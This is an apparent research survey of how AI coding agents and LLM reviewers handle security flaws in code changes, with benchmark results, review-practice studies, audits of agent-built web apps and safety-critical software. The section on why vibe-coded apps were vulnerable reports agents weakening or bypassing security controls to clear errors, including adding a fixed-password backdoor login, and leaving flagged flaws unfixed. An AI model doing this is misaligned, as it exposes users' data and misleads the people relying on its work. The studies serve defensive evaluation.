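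The reviewing agent received the diff, the commit message and the repository, but no Git history or web access. It earned credit only if it explained the root cause, including what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition fails. In a case from Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, a change altered how a function interprets the table number it receives. An unchanged caller in another file still sent numbers in the old form, so the program could use the wrong table. A general warning about bounds at the right line earned no credit, because the reviewer had to connect the change to that caller.

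Each model reviewed each change once. The GPT models ran in Codex CLI and the others in Claude Code.

| Model | Review recall (%) | Flaw explained in the first finding (%) | Findings per change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1 | 46.4–55.5 | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2 | 44.9–57.0 | 3.1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7 | 49.8–58.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 47.2–55.1 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2 | 41.1–47.9 | 2.2 |
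| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8 | 43.8–46.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5 | 42.6–46.4 | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5 | 20.4–26.8 | 2.2 |

Review recall is the share of known flaws that a reviewer finds and correctly explains. The third column gives ranges because the judge did not always identify which finding it had credited. Claude Opus 5.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, but only seven of its own 265 results changed when it replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. The differences among the top four models are small enough to be due to chance.

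Given 100 flawed changes like these, Grok 4.6 would correctly explain the flaw in about 78. In about 20 of the other 22, it would report some other problem instead, and in two it would report nothing. A developer who read only the first finding would see the right explanation for 46 to 55 of the 100 changes, missing between 29 and 41 percent of the model's correct explanations. Every change in the test had a flaw, so these numbers don't estimate how many pull requests are vulnerable.

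### Why the models missed flaws

In 68 percent of misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism. In another 22 percent, it reported nothing. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a request pointing to memory that the program would later free. All eight models reported a problem in that file, but four described it as leaked memory and the three GPT models called it a logic error.

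A developer who fixes the problem described in a wrong warning may leave the real flaw in place. But if the warning points to the right file, a careful developer could still find the flaw. SecPRBench doesn't test how often that happens.

The models found an average of 51.5 percent of logic errors, compared with 73.1 percent of memory-safety flaws. About a third of the logic errors came from the JavaScript engine V8, where recall was lowest overall, but every model also did worse on logic errors in the other projects. Recall also fell when a reviewer needed more files to explain the flaw, from 69.6 percent with one file to 38.5 percent with five or more. Yang and colleagues found a similar decline among changes of comparable size, so large diffs don't fully explain it. This suggests that the models are more likely to miss broken invariants when the guards are far from the code they protect.

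Specialized security harnesses had mixed effects. OpenAI's Codex Security cost about five times as much as ordinary Codex CLI and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it returned no finding on flaws the model had caught in Codex CLI. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points, from 73.8 to 81.5 percent on the 260 changes it completed. But it produced 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5, and its median cost was about ten times as high.

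These results do not show which harness a team should prefer, because Yang and colleagues did not measure precision, the share of reported problems that are real. Codex Security may have spared developers many false alarms when it reported nothing. The judge never credited a report on the paired repaired versions, but this does not settle the question, because the judge could credit only a flaw still present in the code, and the fix had removed it. Most models still reported something on most repaired changes, and Grok 4.6 averaged 3.0 findings on them, nearly as many as on the flawed ones. Some of those findings may describe other real defects.

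The recall figures also can't be applied to authorization flaws in web applications. None of the nine projects is a web application that keeps customers' records, and almost half of the flaws concern memory safety. Memory-safety errors, like SQL injection, are flaws in any program, whereas a missing ownership check is a flaw only if the project's policy requires one. The 86 logic errors are more similar to authorization flaws, but they come from the same browsers, media libraries and other systems software. Recall on authorization flaws could be lower because the policy is often unwritten, or higher because many web endpoints are short and resemble one another.

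### Rejecting a change for the wrong reason

A reviewer can correctly reject a change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the verdict–diagnosis gap and introduces a benchmark, MalPR-Bench, to measure it. The benchmark includes web applications and authorization flaws. For each vulnerable pull request, the researchers wrote down in advance the flaw a reviewer should identify and the facts in the repository that establish it.

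They compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial review tool, with their own system, PRGuard, on 31 vulnerable pull requests. PRGuard proposes a possible flaw, then checks each step of its explanation of the flaw against the repository. The results here are for the version of PRGuard that runs on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| What makes the change unsafe | CodeRabbit rejected | CodeRabbit identified the flaw | PRGuard rejected | PRGuard identified the flaw |
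| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Something visible in the code, such as an unsafe operation or a deleted guard | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| A required guard that nobody added | 9 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

CodeRabbit's gap is mostly in the second row, which covers omission failures. Counting only rejections would have made the two tools look equal on these failures. The comparison is biased towards PRGuard because another version of it originally discovered 12 of the 31 flaws. The difference between how often CodeRabbit rejected flawed changes and how often it identified the flaw does not depend on which tool is better, though the sample is small.

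One of the 12 was in an automation platform that lets users resume a paused run. The new endpoint checked permission for the project named in the web address, but took the run's identifier from the body of the request. Unchanged code then looked up the run without checking that it belonged to that project. A user who had the identifier of another project's run could therefore read that run's stored conversation and approve its pending actions. CodeRabbit rejected the change because of an unrelated problem with how the browser displayed secrets. Fixing only that problem would have left the authorization flaw in place.

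Reviewers did much better when the diff showed a guard being removed. In 37 further cases, Chen and colleagues took a published security fix and reversed a small part that enforced a protection. Both versions of PRGuard, one running GPT-5.5 and the other DeepSeek, identified the flaw in all 37. CodeRabbit did not review these cases. In seven other cases, the researchers submitted a real fix with one protection left out, and each version of PRGuard identified three. Preservation failures may therefore be easier to catch in review than omission failures, at least when the deletion is easy to see. But the 37 reversals were small, and a deleted line is much easier to notice in a short diff than in a large refactoring.

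Reviewers also sometimes identified a flaw without rejecting the change. The GPT-5.5 version rejected only 26 of the 37 changes whose flaws it described, so a team that looked only at its verdict would have merged the other 11. Across the benchmark, the two versions wrongly rejected five and four of 50 repaired changes.

Of the 31 flaws, seven required evidence from files outside the change. CodeRabbit identified none of those seven, compared with 16 of the other 24. Giving a reviewer the whole repository may not be enough. Chen and colleagues let a Codex agent search freely in three cases where the evidence it needed was in a similar component with no direct link to the changed code. The agent rejected the change in four of six runs but never identified the flaw. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they are consistent with CodeRabbit's results.

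### How many agent-written changes people review

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), by Li, Zhang and Hassan, found that 58.2 percent of agent-written pull requests received no explicit review, compared with 75.3 percent of human-written ones. The study examined GitHub projects with more than 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in mid-2025. Agents' changes were therefore more likely than people's to receive an explicit review. Guo and colleagues also report the 58.2 percent figure, but readers can't learn this from that figure alone.

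The figure also covers all pull requests, not only merged ones, and the projects merged 38 to 65 percent of submissions, depending on the agent. It counts only reviews recorded on GitHub, so a change that a maintainer read carefully and merged without comment counts as unreviewed. Reviews by bots do count, so the share with no recorded human review was higher than 58.2 percent.

Later studies give very different numbers because they count different things:

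| Study | What it counted | Agent-written (%) | Human-written (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Rise of AI Teammates* | All pull requests with no recorded review by a person or bot | 58.2 | 75.3 |
| Duma and colleagues | All pull requests with no recorded human review, in repositories that had both kinds | 69.9 | 69.2 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged pull requests with no human review | Over 50 in mid-2025, falling towards 14 by early 2026 | About 14 |

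The second row is from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026). Within the same repositories, people took part in reviewing agents' pull requests about as often as other people's, but more of their comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check. These instructions made up 25.9 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 1.6 percent on people's. In a wider sample that included repositories with no human-written pull requests to compare, 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests had no recorded review and only 15.9 percent had any human participation.

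The third row is the most relevant to how much agent-written code gets merged unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed projects over time and found that they had begun to review agents' changes much as they review people's. Earlier studies found less review. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests (22 percent), although reviewers can approve a pull request without commenting. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of AI-co-authored pull requests from contributors who had not previously owned any of the project's code were merged without explicit review.

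Even a recorded human review may not be independent. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5 percent. Agents' changes appear to receive more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. For invariants, it seems safer to count the developer as the author. Someone who asked for duplicate code to be removed will naturally check that the duplication is gone, but may be no more likely than the agent to consider whether the change breaks an invariant.

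The amount of code to review has also grown since most of these data were collected. Guo and colleagues cite GitHub's estimate that agents drafted 17 percent of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40 percent in September. Agarwal and colleagues observed a fall in unreviewed merges before this increase, so the fall may not have lasted.

### What human reviewers catch

None of these studies gave human reviewers agent-written code with known flaws and counted how many they found, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' recall in SecPRBench. The benchmark can't supply one because it includes only flaws that became published vulnerabilities, which leaves out any that people caught before merging. Projects merged all 265 changes with their flaws, so any human reviewers of those changes would automatically score zero.

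Developers' accounts of how they review agent code give some reason for concern. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51 percent of developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking agent code, and 55 percent had difficulty with large changes or changes to several files. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. Only 56 percent said they inspected diffs, and 21 percent relied on another developer to review agents' work. A developer who compares the result with the request but never opens the diff would have approved the invoice clean-up, because the page still worked and the duplication was gone.

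Reviewers may also become less careful with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests over about seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the latest tenth, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

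Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, with reviewers inspecting less after many uneventful approvals. But they did not measure code quality. The agents received updates during the study, and if their code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments would be reasonable. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found rising approval but not the expected shift towards lower-effort comments. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer attention or more mistakes to correct.

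Agent-written changes do contain flaws for reviewers to find. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) identified 675 security-related pull requests written by agents and found that these changes themselves introduced recurring weaknesses, including injection flaws and path traversal.

### Whether agents can replace human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over routine review, partly because human review is already weak. The paper cites earlier research at Microsoft suggesting that human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and rarely catch deep logic errors. Agents make this worse by producing more code than people can read, so approval becomes a formality. A reviewing agent can read the surrounding files and tests, works at any hour and costs little. People would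 still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible.

The claim about cost is well supported. In SecPRBench, a review by Claude Opus 5.5 took an average of 1.4 minutes and cost an estimated $0.44. The survey and the rising approval rates also make it plausible that many human approvals are superficial. But poor human review does not make agent review sufficient, and Monperrus offers no new experiment. Much of the evidence of agents' ability comes from SWE-bench, which uses projects' own tests to judge whether agents have resolved real issues. Those results are weak evidence of whether agents would notice a missing guard.

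Monperrus also describes agent reviews as deterministic, which the MalPR-Bench results contradict. When Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard twice on the same 44 pull requests, up to a quarter of its verdicts changed, depending on the model.

Another objection is that an agent reviewer may miss the kinds of flaws that agents write. Sun and colleagues found that agents can often recognise their own flaws when asked. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models recognised the flaws in 70 of 89 programs they had written, though here too all the code was known to be vulnerable. The author and reviewer may still miss the same flaws when one company supplies both. In the mid-2025 data from *The Rise of AI Teammates*, GitHub Copilot's review bot wrote 91 percent of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests.

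Monperrus proposes using several independent agents, preferably based on different models, and merging only if they agree. SecPRBench gives a sense of what this could achieve. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 together explained 89.8 percent of the flaws, compared with 78.1 percent for Grok alone. Adding the other five models raised the total only to 91.3 percent. If the models' errors were independent, the researchers would have expected fewer than one flaw to escape all eight, but 23 did. Strict judging may account for some of those, but the models probably share weaknesses.

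GLM 5.3 reported at least one problem on 97.4 percent of the repaired changes in SecPRBench. If any finding blocked a merge, a group of reviewers that included GLM would stop nearly every change, and someone would have to decide which findings mattered. A stricter threshold for blocking would let more changes through, but without a measure of precision, nobody can tell how many real flaws would get through with them.

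The exception for high-risk changes is the weakest part of the proposal for protecting invariants. Monperrus lists refactorings, bug fixes and incremental features among the changes that need only an agent's approval. The invoice clean-up was a refactoring, and the PDF download was an incremental feature. Neither request mentioned security, and neither change needed to touch a permissions file. A team could instead require human approval for any change to code that reads or writes customers' records, regardless of the type of change requested. Even that rule would miss a change to a shared helper unless the team also tracked which endpoints use it.

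Agarwal and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review and concluded that agents' effect on software depends on the expertise of the people involved and how the team organises review. This theory still needs testing, because it is based on practitioners' opinions, some of them from companies that sell review tools. It fits the difference between the kinds of flaw in MalPR-Bench. An agent can point out that a change deletes an ownership check, but if no check ever existed and the policy is unwritten, someone on the team has to tell the reviewer who is allowed to see the record.

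## What merged and deployed code shows

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks that researchers designed. Public repositories also hold tens of thousands of changes that agents made in ordinary work, and some applications that agents built almost entirely are live on the internet. These sources show what happens in practice, but researchers can count only the problems that leave a record. A lost ownership check may leave none until one customer requests another customer's invoice.

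### Agents' pull requests compared with people's

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people. All the pull requests came from projects with more than 100 stars, and the human ones came only from projects that also had agent pull requests. The data end in July 2025, so the results describe agents that are now more than a year old.

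Kraishan compared agents' and people's pull requests for security smells, which are patterns in code that often accompany a vulnerability, such as a password written into the source. He used fixed text patterns to search for eight kinds of smell in the lines added by 8,933 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests. At least one smell appeared in 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of the people's.

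Kraishan reports this difference as an odds ratio of 0.63. The odds of a smell are the share of pull requests that have one divided by the share that do not, and the odds ratio compares the two groups:

```
agents:  2.9 / 97.1 = 0.030
people:  4.6 / 95.4 = 0.048

odds ratio = 0.030 / 0.048 = about 0.63
```

A ratio of 1 would mean smells were equally common in both groups. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.47 to 0.85, which excludes 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The difference came mainly from two kinds of smell. Passwords and other credentials appeared in 0.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 2.2 percent of people's. Code that runs text as a program appeared in 0.2 percent of agents' pull requests and 0.8 percent of people's.

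The rate varied by agent, from 1.6 percent for Cursor to 9.5 percent for Claude Code. Claude Code's pull requests were also much larger than those written by people, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52, so each had more code in which a smell could appear. Only 241 of Claude Code's pull requests were in the languages that Kraishan searched.

This method would miss a lost authorization check because none of the eight patterns concerns authorization and the search ignores deleted lines. In the invoice clean-up, it would find no match in the new helper and skip the deleted owner comparison. It would also miss the unguarded PDF download, because a missing check has no text to match. The odds ratio is good evidence that these agents made fewer of certain recognisable mistakes, but it doesn't measure whether they preserved invariants.

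Comparing the whole program before and after each change would be better. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026) describes a plan to do this for pull requests that mention security, using Semgrep with its default rules. However, Semgrep found none of the 30 access-control flaws in BAC-Bench.

### Reverts and follow-up work

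Kraishan also followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if a later commit to the file it changed most had a message describing a revert, which is a commit that undoes an earlier one. Churn is the number of later commits to that file per 100 lines the pull request changed.

| Author | Reverted within 90 days (%) | Odds ratio against people | Churn compared with people's |
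| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1 | 0.50 | About the same |
| Claude Code | 10.5 | 0.90 | Lower |
| Cursor | 11.4 | 1.00 | Very slightly lower |
| People | 11.5 | – | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5 | 1.10 | Slightly lower |
| Devin | 14.5 | 1.31 | About the same |

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates clearly different from people's. Codex's low rate may depend heavily on one project. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied the same 33,596 agent pull requests and found that 8,913 of them came from a single repository. Only Codex submitted that many in total, so most of them were probably Codex's. Kraishan capped the number of human pull requests per project, but not the number of agent ones.

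Claude Code's churn is low partly because the formula divides by the size of the change. The median was 0.5 commits per 100 lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. Without the division, the difference was negligible.

Reverts are also a weak signal of lost guards because developers revert changes when they notice problems. After the invoice clean-up, Alice still sees her invoices and staff still see everyone's, so nobody has a reason to complain. The change could easily go 90 days without being reverted and count as a success.

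### Changes meant to improve security

Siddiq and colleagues searched agents' pull requests for security-related words, read the 2,598 matches by hand, and confirmed 1,293 whose main purpose was to prevent, detect or repair a security problem. These made up 3.8 percent of all the agent pull requests in the dataset. Among them, 377 involved authentication or authorization and 957 included refactoring, so agents often restructure code in the same change that alters its protections.

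Projects accepted these pull requests less often than others:

| Pull requests | Merged (% of those closed) |
| --- | --- |
| Agents', about security | 61.5 |
| Agents', other | 77.3 |
| People's, about security | 79.2 |
| People's, other | 83.5 |

The gap between the first two rows mostly reflects the size of the changes. Siddiq and colleagues divided the agents' pull requests into three groups by description length, a rough measure of how much each one changed. In the groups with short and medium descriptions, projects merged about 86 percent of the security changes and 84 to 85 percent of the others. Only in the group with long descriptions, which held three quarters of the security changes, did projects merge a smaller share of security changes (53.4 percent) than of others (60.2 percent). The comparison with people doesn't adjust for size, so size may explain part of that gap too.

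Projects merged 86.6 percent of Codex's security changes but 49.6 percent of Copilot's. The median description was 42 words for Codex's changes and 336 for Copilot's, so the two agents were probably doing different kinds of work.

Siddiq and colleagues did not test the code, so a merge or rejection does not show whether a security change was correct. Their results are more useful for showing where reviewers spend their attention. The median security change stayed open for nearly four hours, compared with about seven minutes for agents' other changes. Codex accounts for much of that difference because it submitted most of the pull requests and projects usually closed its pull requests within minutes, but security changes took longer for all five agents.

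Extra scrutiny for changes labelled as security work would not have protected the invoice rule, because the clean-up would have been among the "other" changes.

### Applications that agents built almost entirely

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited live web applications that agents had built from scratch. They began with GitHub repositories containing traces of Claude Code or of Lovable, a platform where an agent builds an application from a user's description.

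| Selection step | Repositories left |
| --- | --- |
| Contains traces of Claude Code or Lovable | 74,800 |
| Is a documented application of moderate size | 38,078 |
| AI made the first commit and at least 90 percent of all commits and lines | 9,041 |
| Is a web application with a working public site | 984 |
| Random sample for the audit | 200 |

Two agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, audited each application twice, with different security instructions each time. Together they reported 11,150 flaws. Deng and colleagues merged duplicates and kept only the flaws that AI had introduced, which reduced the total to 2,125. Another agent traced each of these through the code and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers then separately examined each remaining flaw and confirmed the 1,186 that both judged an attacker could exploit.

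Of the 200 applications, 182 (91 percent) had at least one flaw, and the median among those 182 was six. The researchers rated 18.5 percent of the flaws critical and 47.3 percent high severity. Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 flaws (28.6 percent) in 64 percent of the applications. Of those flaws, 79 percent were critical or high severity, a larger share than among flaws overall.

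Two outside researchers reviewed 20 of the audited repositories without seeing the reports and found nothing the audit had missed, so its miss rate is probably below 15 percent.

The study doesn't compare these applications with ones that people built. Deng and colleagues list OWASP's figure of 3.7 percent for the share of applications with broken access control, but warn against comparing it directly with their own 64 percent, because OWASP's data cover different software and were collected with different detection methods. A fair comparison would apply the same audit to human-built applications of similar age, size and purpose, ideally without telling the auditors who wrote the code. Without that comparison, the 91 percent figure shows that these applications were unsafe, but not that they were less safe than what their owners or a hired developer would have built.

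### Why those applications were vulnerable

Deng and colleagues read the code and its history to work out how each flaw arose. In 658 cases (55.5 percent), the agent did not follow a security rule that the request didn't state, such as checking permissions on the server. These are omission failures. In 100 cases (8.4 percent), the agent weakened or bypassed a security control to make an error go away, which is usually a preservation failure. One agent could not get a login service to work, so it added a second way to log in with a fixed username and password.

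Another 110 flaws came from protection that covered only part of an application. In one example, an agent wrote a check for a valid access key and applied it to a new group of endpoints, but left open 11 older ones that had never had the check.

These counts do not show that agents are better at keeping guards than at writing them, because new software has had few guards to lose. In the wider collection of 9,041 applications, the median time from first to last commit was about eight days. A billing system that has run for ten years may have hundreds of guards.

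For 70 of the flaws, the researchers also restored the code to its state before the flaw, asked an agent to implement the same functionality, and checked whether the flaw came back. The agent used GPT-5.6-Terra and attempted each case three times under each condition.

| Original cause | Short request (% of runs with the flaw) | Request adds "ready for production" | Agent has security instructions | Request gives technical details |
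| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent weakened a control to fix an error | 48.1 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 55.6 |
| Agent missed an unstated rule | 24.2 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 36.4 |
| All causes | 25.7 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 45.7 |

The first row is some of the most direct evidence available on whether agents preserve invariants, and its rate with the short request was the highest of any cause. It suggests that an agent trying to clear an error will often remove or weaken a guard to do so. But the row covers only nine cases, and in each one an agent had already made this mistake, so the rate across all bug fixes is likely to be far lower.

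The agent did worse when the request included technical detail. Deng and colleagues think this is because it followed a detailed specification literally and used less of its own judgement. A more capable model, GPT-5.6-Sol, did no better overall than Terra. Across all conditions, 434 runs reproduced the flaw. In 90 of those, the agent acknowledged the risk but did not fix the flaw, often adding a warning or a comment instead.

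### Two access failures at Lovable

The best-documented incident of this kind involves Lovable's database rules. In the applications it generated, the user's browser sent requests straight to the database with a key that anyone could read. The only guard was row-level security, a set of rules in the database that determine which rows each request may read or change. For the billing application, such a rule might be:

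```sql
CREATE POLICY "customers read their own invoices"
ON invoices FOR SELECT TO authenticated
USING (auth.uid() = owner_id);
```

If the rule is missing, Bob can edit the request his browser sends and receive the entire invoice table. Palmer describes doing this in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025). In March 2025, he obtained about 500 users' email addresses from Linkable, a site built with Lovable. Palmer and a colleague then ran a script on the home pages of 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. It found 303 endpoints with inadequate rules in 170 projects (10.3 percent). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services. The script did not log in or go beyond the home pages, so it could have missed other exposed data.

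This was mainly a failure of omission. *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) traces it to rules that were missing or insufficient by default in the projects Lovable generated, and there is no sign that a later edit removed them.

Lovable responded with a scanner that tested whether a table had any rule, but not whether the rule was right. A rule ending in `USING (true)` would pass the scan while letting everyone read every row. When Palmer returned to Linkable in May, the database appeared to enforce its rules on requests from logged-in users, but removing the login details from a request bypassed them. Palmer inserted a record marked as paid without paying.

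*CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), confirms that attackers could read or write tables in the generated sites without logging in. The entry is marked as disputed. Lovable objects that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data, so the dispute is over who was at fault. Palmer worked for Replit, which also offers a coding platform, and so had a commercial interest in the answer. Still, many of Lovable's customers could not have known that they needed such a rule.

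A later incident on Lovable's own platform was a preservation failure. By December 2025, the company had made users' projects, and their chats with the agent, private by default. In February 2026, while unifying permissions in its backend, it "accidentally re-enabled access to chats on public projects", The Stack reported. The clean-up removed a working protection, much as in the invoice example. It is unclear whether an agent or a person made the change, so the incident shows how this kind of failure can happen but can't be counted as an agent's error.

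### Counting vulnerabilities by who wrote the code

Several projects have tried to count vulnerabilities that involve agents. Their totals depend heavily on how they decide whether an agent took part and on whether they look at the commit that caused a flaw or the one that fixed it.

*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined vulnerability fixes for signs of an agent, usually a line in the commit message naming one as co-author. It searched the commits cited by 35,774 advisories (published notices of vulnerabilities) that GitHub had reviewed by September 2026. The search found signs for 498 advisories, but 29 were removed because the supposed agent was one of two human contributors named Devin. Of the 469 left, 448 credited an agent directly. For the other 21, the only sign was that a cited commit had added instruction or configuration files for an agent.

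The 469 advisories made up 1.0 percent of those published in 2025 and 4.1 percent of those published in 2026, with monthly shares of 6.4 to 9.9 percent from July to September. Agents are therefore taking part in security repairs, including repairs to access rules. Thirty-two of the advisories concerned incorrect authorization and 29 concerned missing authorization, both close to the usual share for the months in question. These figures don't measure how safe agents' code is, because an agent that helps repair a flaw may have had nothing to do with creating it, and some of the cited commits may contain only tests or a copy of the fix for an older version.

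According to AppSec Labs, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traces each published vulnerability back through the project's history to the commit that introduced it, then checks that commit for more than 15 signatures of AI tools. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code and rated 43 of them critical or high.

This method can catch cases like one at the data company Snowflake. *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake's Internal Jira* (Nagli, 2026) reports that a June 2026 commit named Copilot Autofix, GitHub's automatic repair tool, as co-author. The commit let anyone run commands in the project's automated build system by opening an issue with a specially written title. Five days later, an agent belonging to the security company Wiz found the flaw and used it to reach Snowflake's internal issue tracker. Anyone could trace the flaw to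 an AI tool because the co-author line had not been removed.

The line is often lost. Segal and colleagues point out that combining several commits into one before merging can remove the names of co-authors. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* quotes Hanqing Zhao, one of the Radar's researchers, on OpenClaw, a project that has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written. The Radar could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of those advisories. From cases like this, Zhao estimates that the true total is five to ten times the Radar's count. That estimate is very uncertain because it relies on a few projects where the gap is known to be large.

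For the same reason, dividing 78 by the 46,831 advisories the Radar scanned would not give AI's share of vulnerabilities. Only 24 percent of those advisories had a recorded fix, which is where tracing a flaw to its origin usually starts, and AI may have written some of the commits that carry no AI signature.

Trends in the counts are hard to interpret too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives the Radar's monthly totals for 2026 as 6 in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The rise could come from more AI-written code, better labelling of commits or more reporting of flaws in general. Reporting did increase. Segal and colleagues found that GitHub's reviewed advisories peaked at 422 a month in 2025 but ranged from 1,366 to 1,704 a month between March and July 2026.

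Neither project separates preservation failures from omission failures. The Radar's data could help, because it identifies the commit that introduced each flaw. A researcher could read those commits and count how many deleted or weakened an existing guard. Finding guards that a commit bypassed without changing, like the one in the clinic's booking site, would also require reading the surrounding code.

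## Software whose failure can injure people

If an agent removes an ownership check from a billing application, the company can restore it and notify its customers. If an agent removes a check from a car's brakes, an aircraft's flight controls or an infusion pump, someone may be hurt before anybody notices. Makers of these products therefore have to show before release that the software obeys its safety rules, and show it again when the software changes. Published standards describe how:

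| Standard | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, with stricter demands for more dangerous hazards |
| DO-178C | Development and verification of software that runs on aircraft |
| IEC 62304 | The life cycle of medical-device software, from requirements to maintenance |
| MISRA C | Coding rules for C programs in critical systems |

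According to *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), makers of medical devices must link their safety documents to requirements, design decisions, software components and test evidence. Engineers call this traceability, which *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes as the ability to follow a requirement forwards and backwards.

In the infusion pump, a comment above the motor code's dose check might cite the requirement that no dose, whatever its source, may exceed the limit. If an agent deleted both the check and the comment, a tool that looks for requirements with no linked code could report the gap. If the agent deleted only the check, the tool would miss the deletion because the comment would still link the requirement to the code.

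*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that under DO-178C, evidence must support the specific objective a team cites it for and pass review by someone who did not produce it. Ordinary projects are often less strict, and the developer who invoked an agent may be the only person who reviews its change.

There is little evidence about how coding agents handle software whose failure can injure people. For web and systems software, researchers have tested agents on hundreds of real features and flawed changes and have audited live applications. For software that controls physical equipment, the main 2026 evaluations are a study at one automotive company and two sets of simulated tasks. In all three, the models wrote new code, so the results do not show how often agents remove existing safety checks. A search for 2026 research found no test of coding agents on aviation or medical-device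 code.

### A coding assistant for vehicle software

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for C and C++ code at AUMOVIO, an automotive supplier. The researchers worked for AUMOVIO or for Amazon Web Services, which provided the assistant, and both companies had an interest in its success.

The assistant has three tools. `generate` writes the body of a function, `edit` revises existing code, and `verify` checks code against a set of rules. The assistant can call `verify`, and developers can also run it directly on any code, including their own. Zinovyeva and colleagues separated the tools because a model that has just written some code is bad at judging whether that code needs checking.

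The study tested code generation on 822 functions from AUMOVIO's production software. For each function, the models received its signature, documentation, linked requirements and the rules. Some versions of the model Qwen3 32B were also fine-tuned (trained further) on AUMOVIO's existing functions. The table gives the average number of rule violations per function.

| Code written by | Coding rules, C | Architecture rules, C | Coding rules, C++ | Architecture rules, C++ |
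| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B, prompt only | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompt only | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, prompt only | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

Prompting alone gave the fewest violations in C. Fine-tuning on data without near-duplicates reduced violations in C++ but increased them in C. In both languages, this fine-tuning moved Qwen's coding score towards that of the engineers whose code the model was trained on. Every model had the rules in its prompt, so the study does not show how many violations the prompt prevented.

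The engineers' high violation count in C does not mean that their code was less safe. They often left out a check because the calling code had already made it, and the checkers counted each missing check as a violation. The models added checks everywhere, which improved their scores, but in a vehicle the extra checks use memory and make the code's running time harder to predict.

The checkers search for text patterns, so Zinovyeva and colleagues left out every rule that requires following data through the program. They did not compile or test the generated functions, or check that the functions met their requirements. One example in the study requires engine speed to stay between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute, but a function could accept 9,000 without breaking a pattern rule. The researchers recommend established automotive checking tools for production use.

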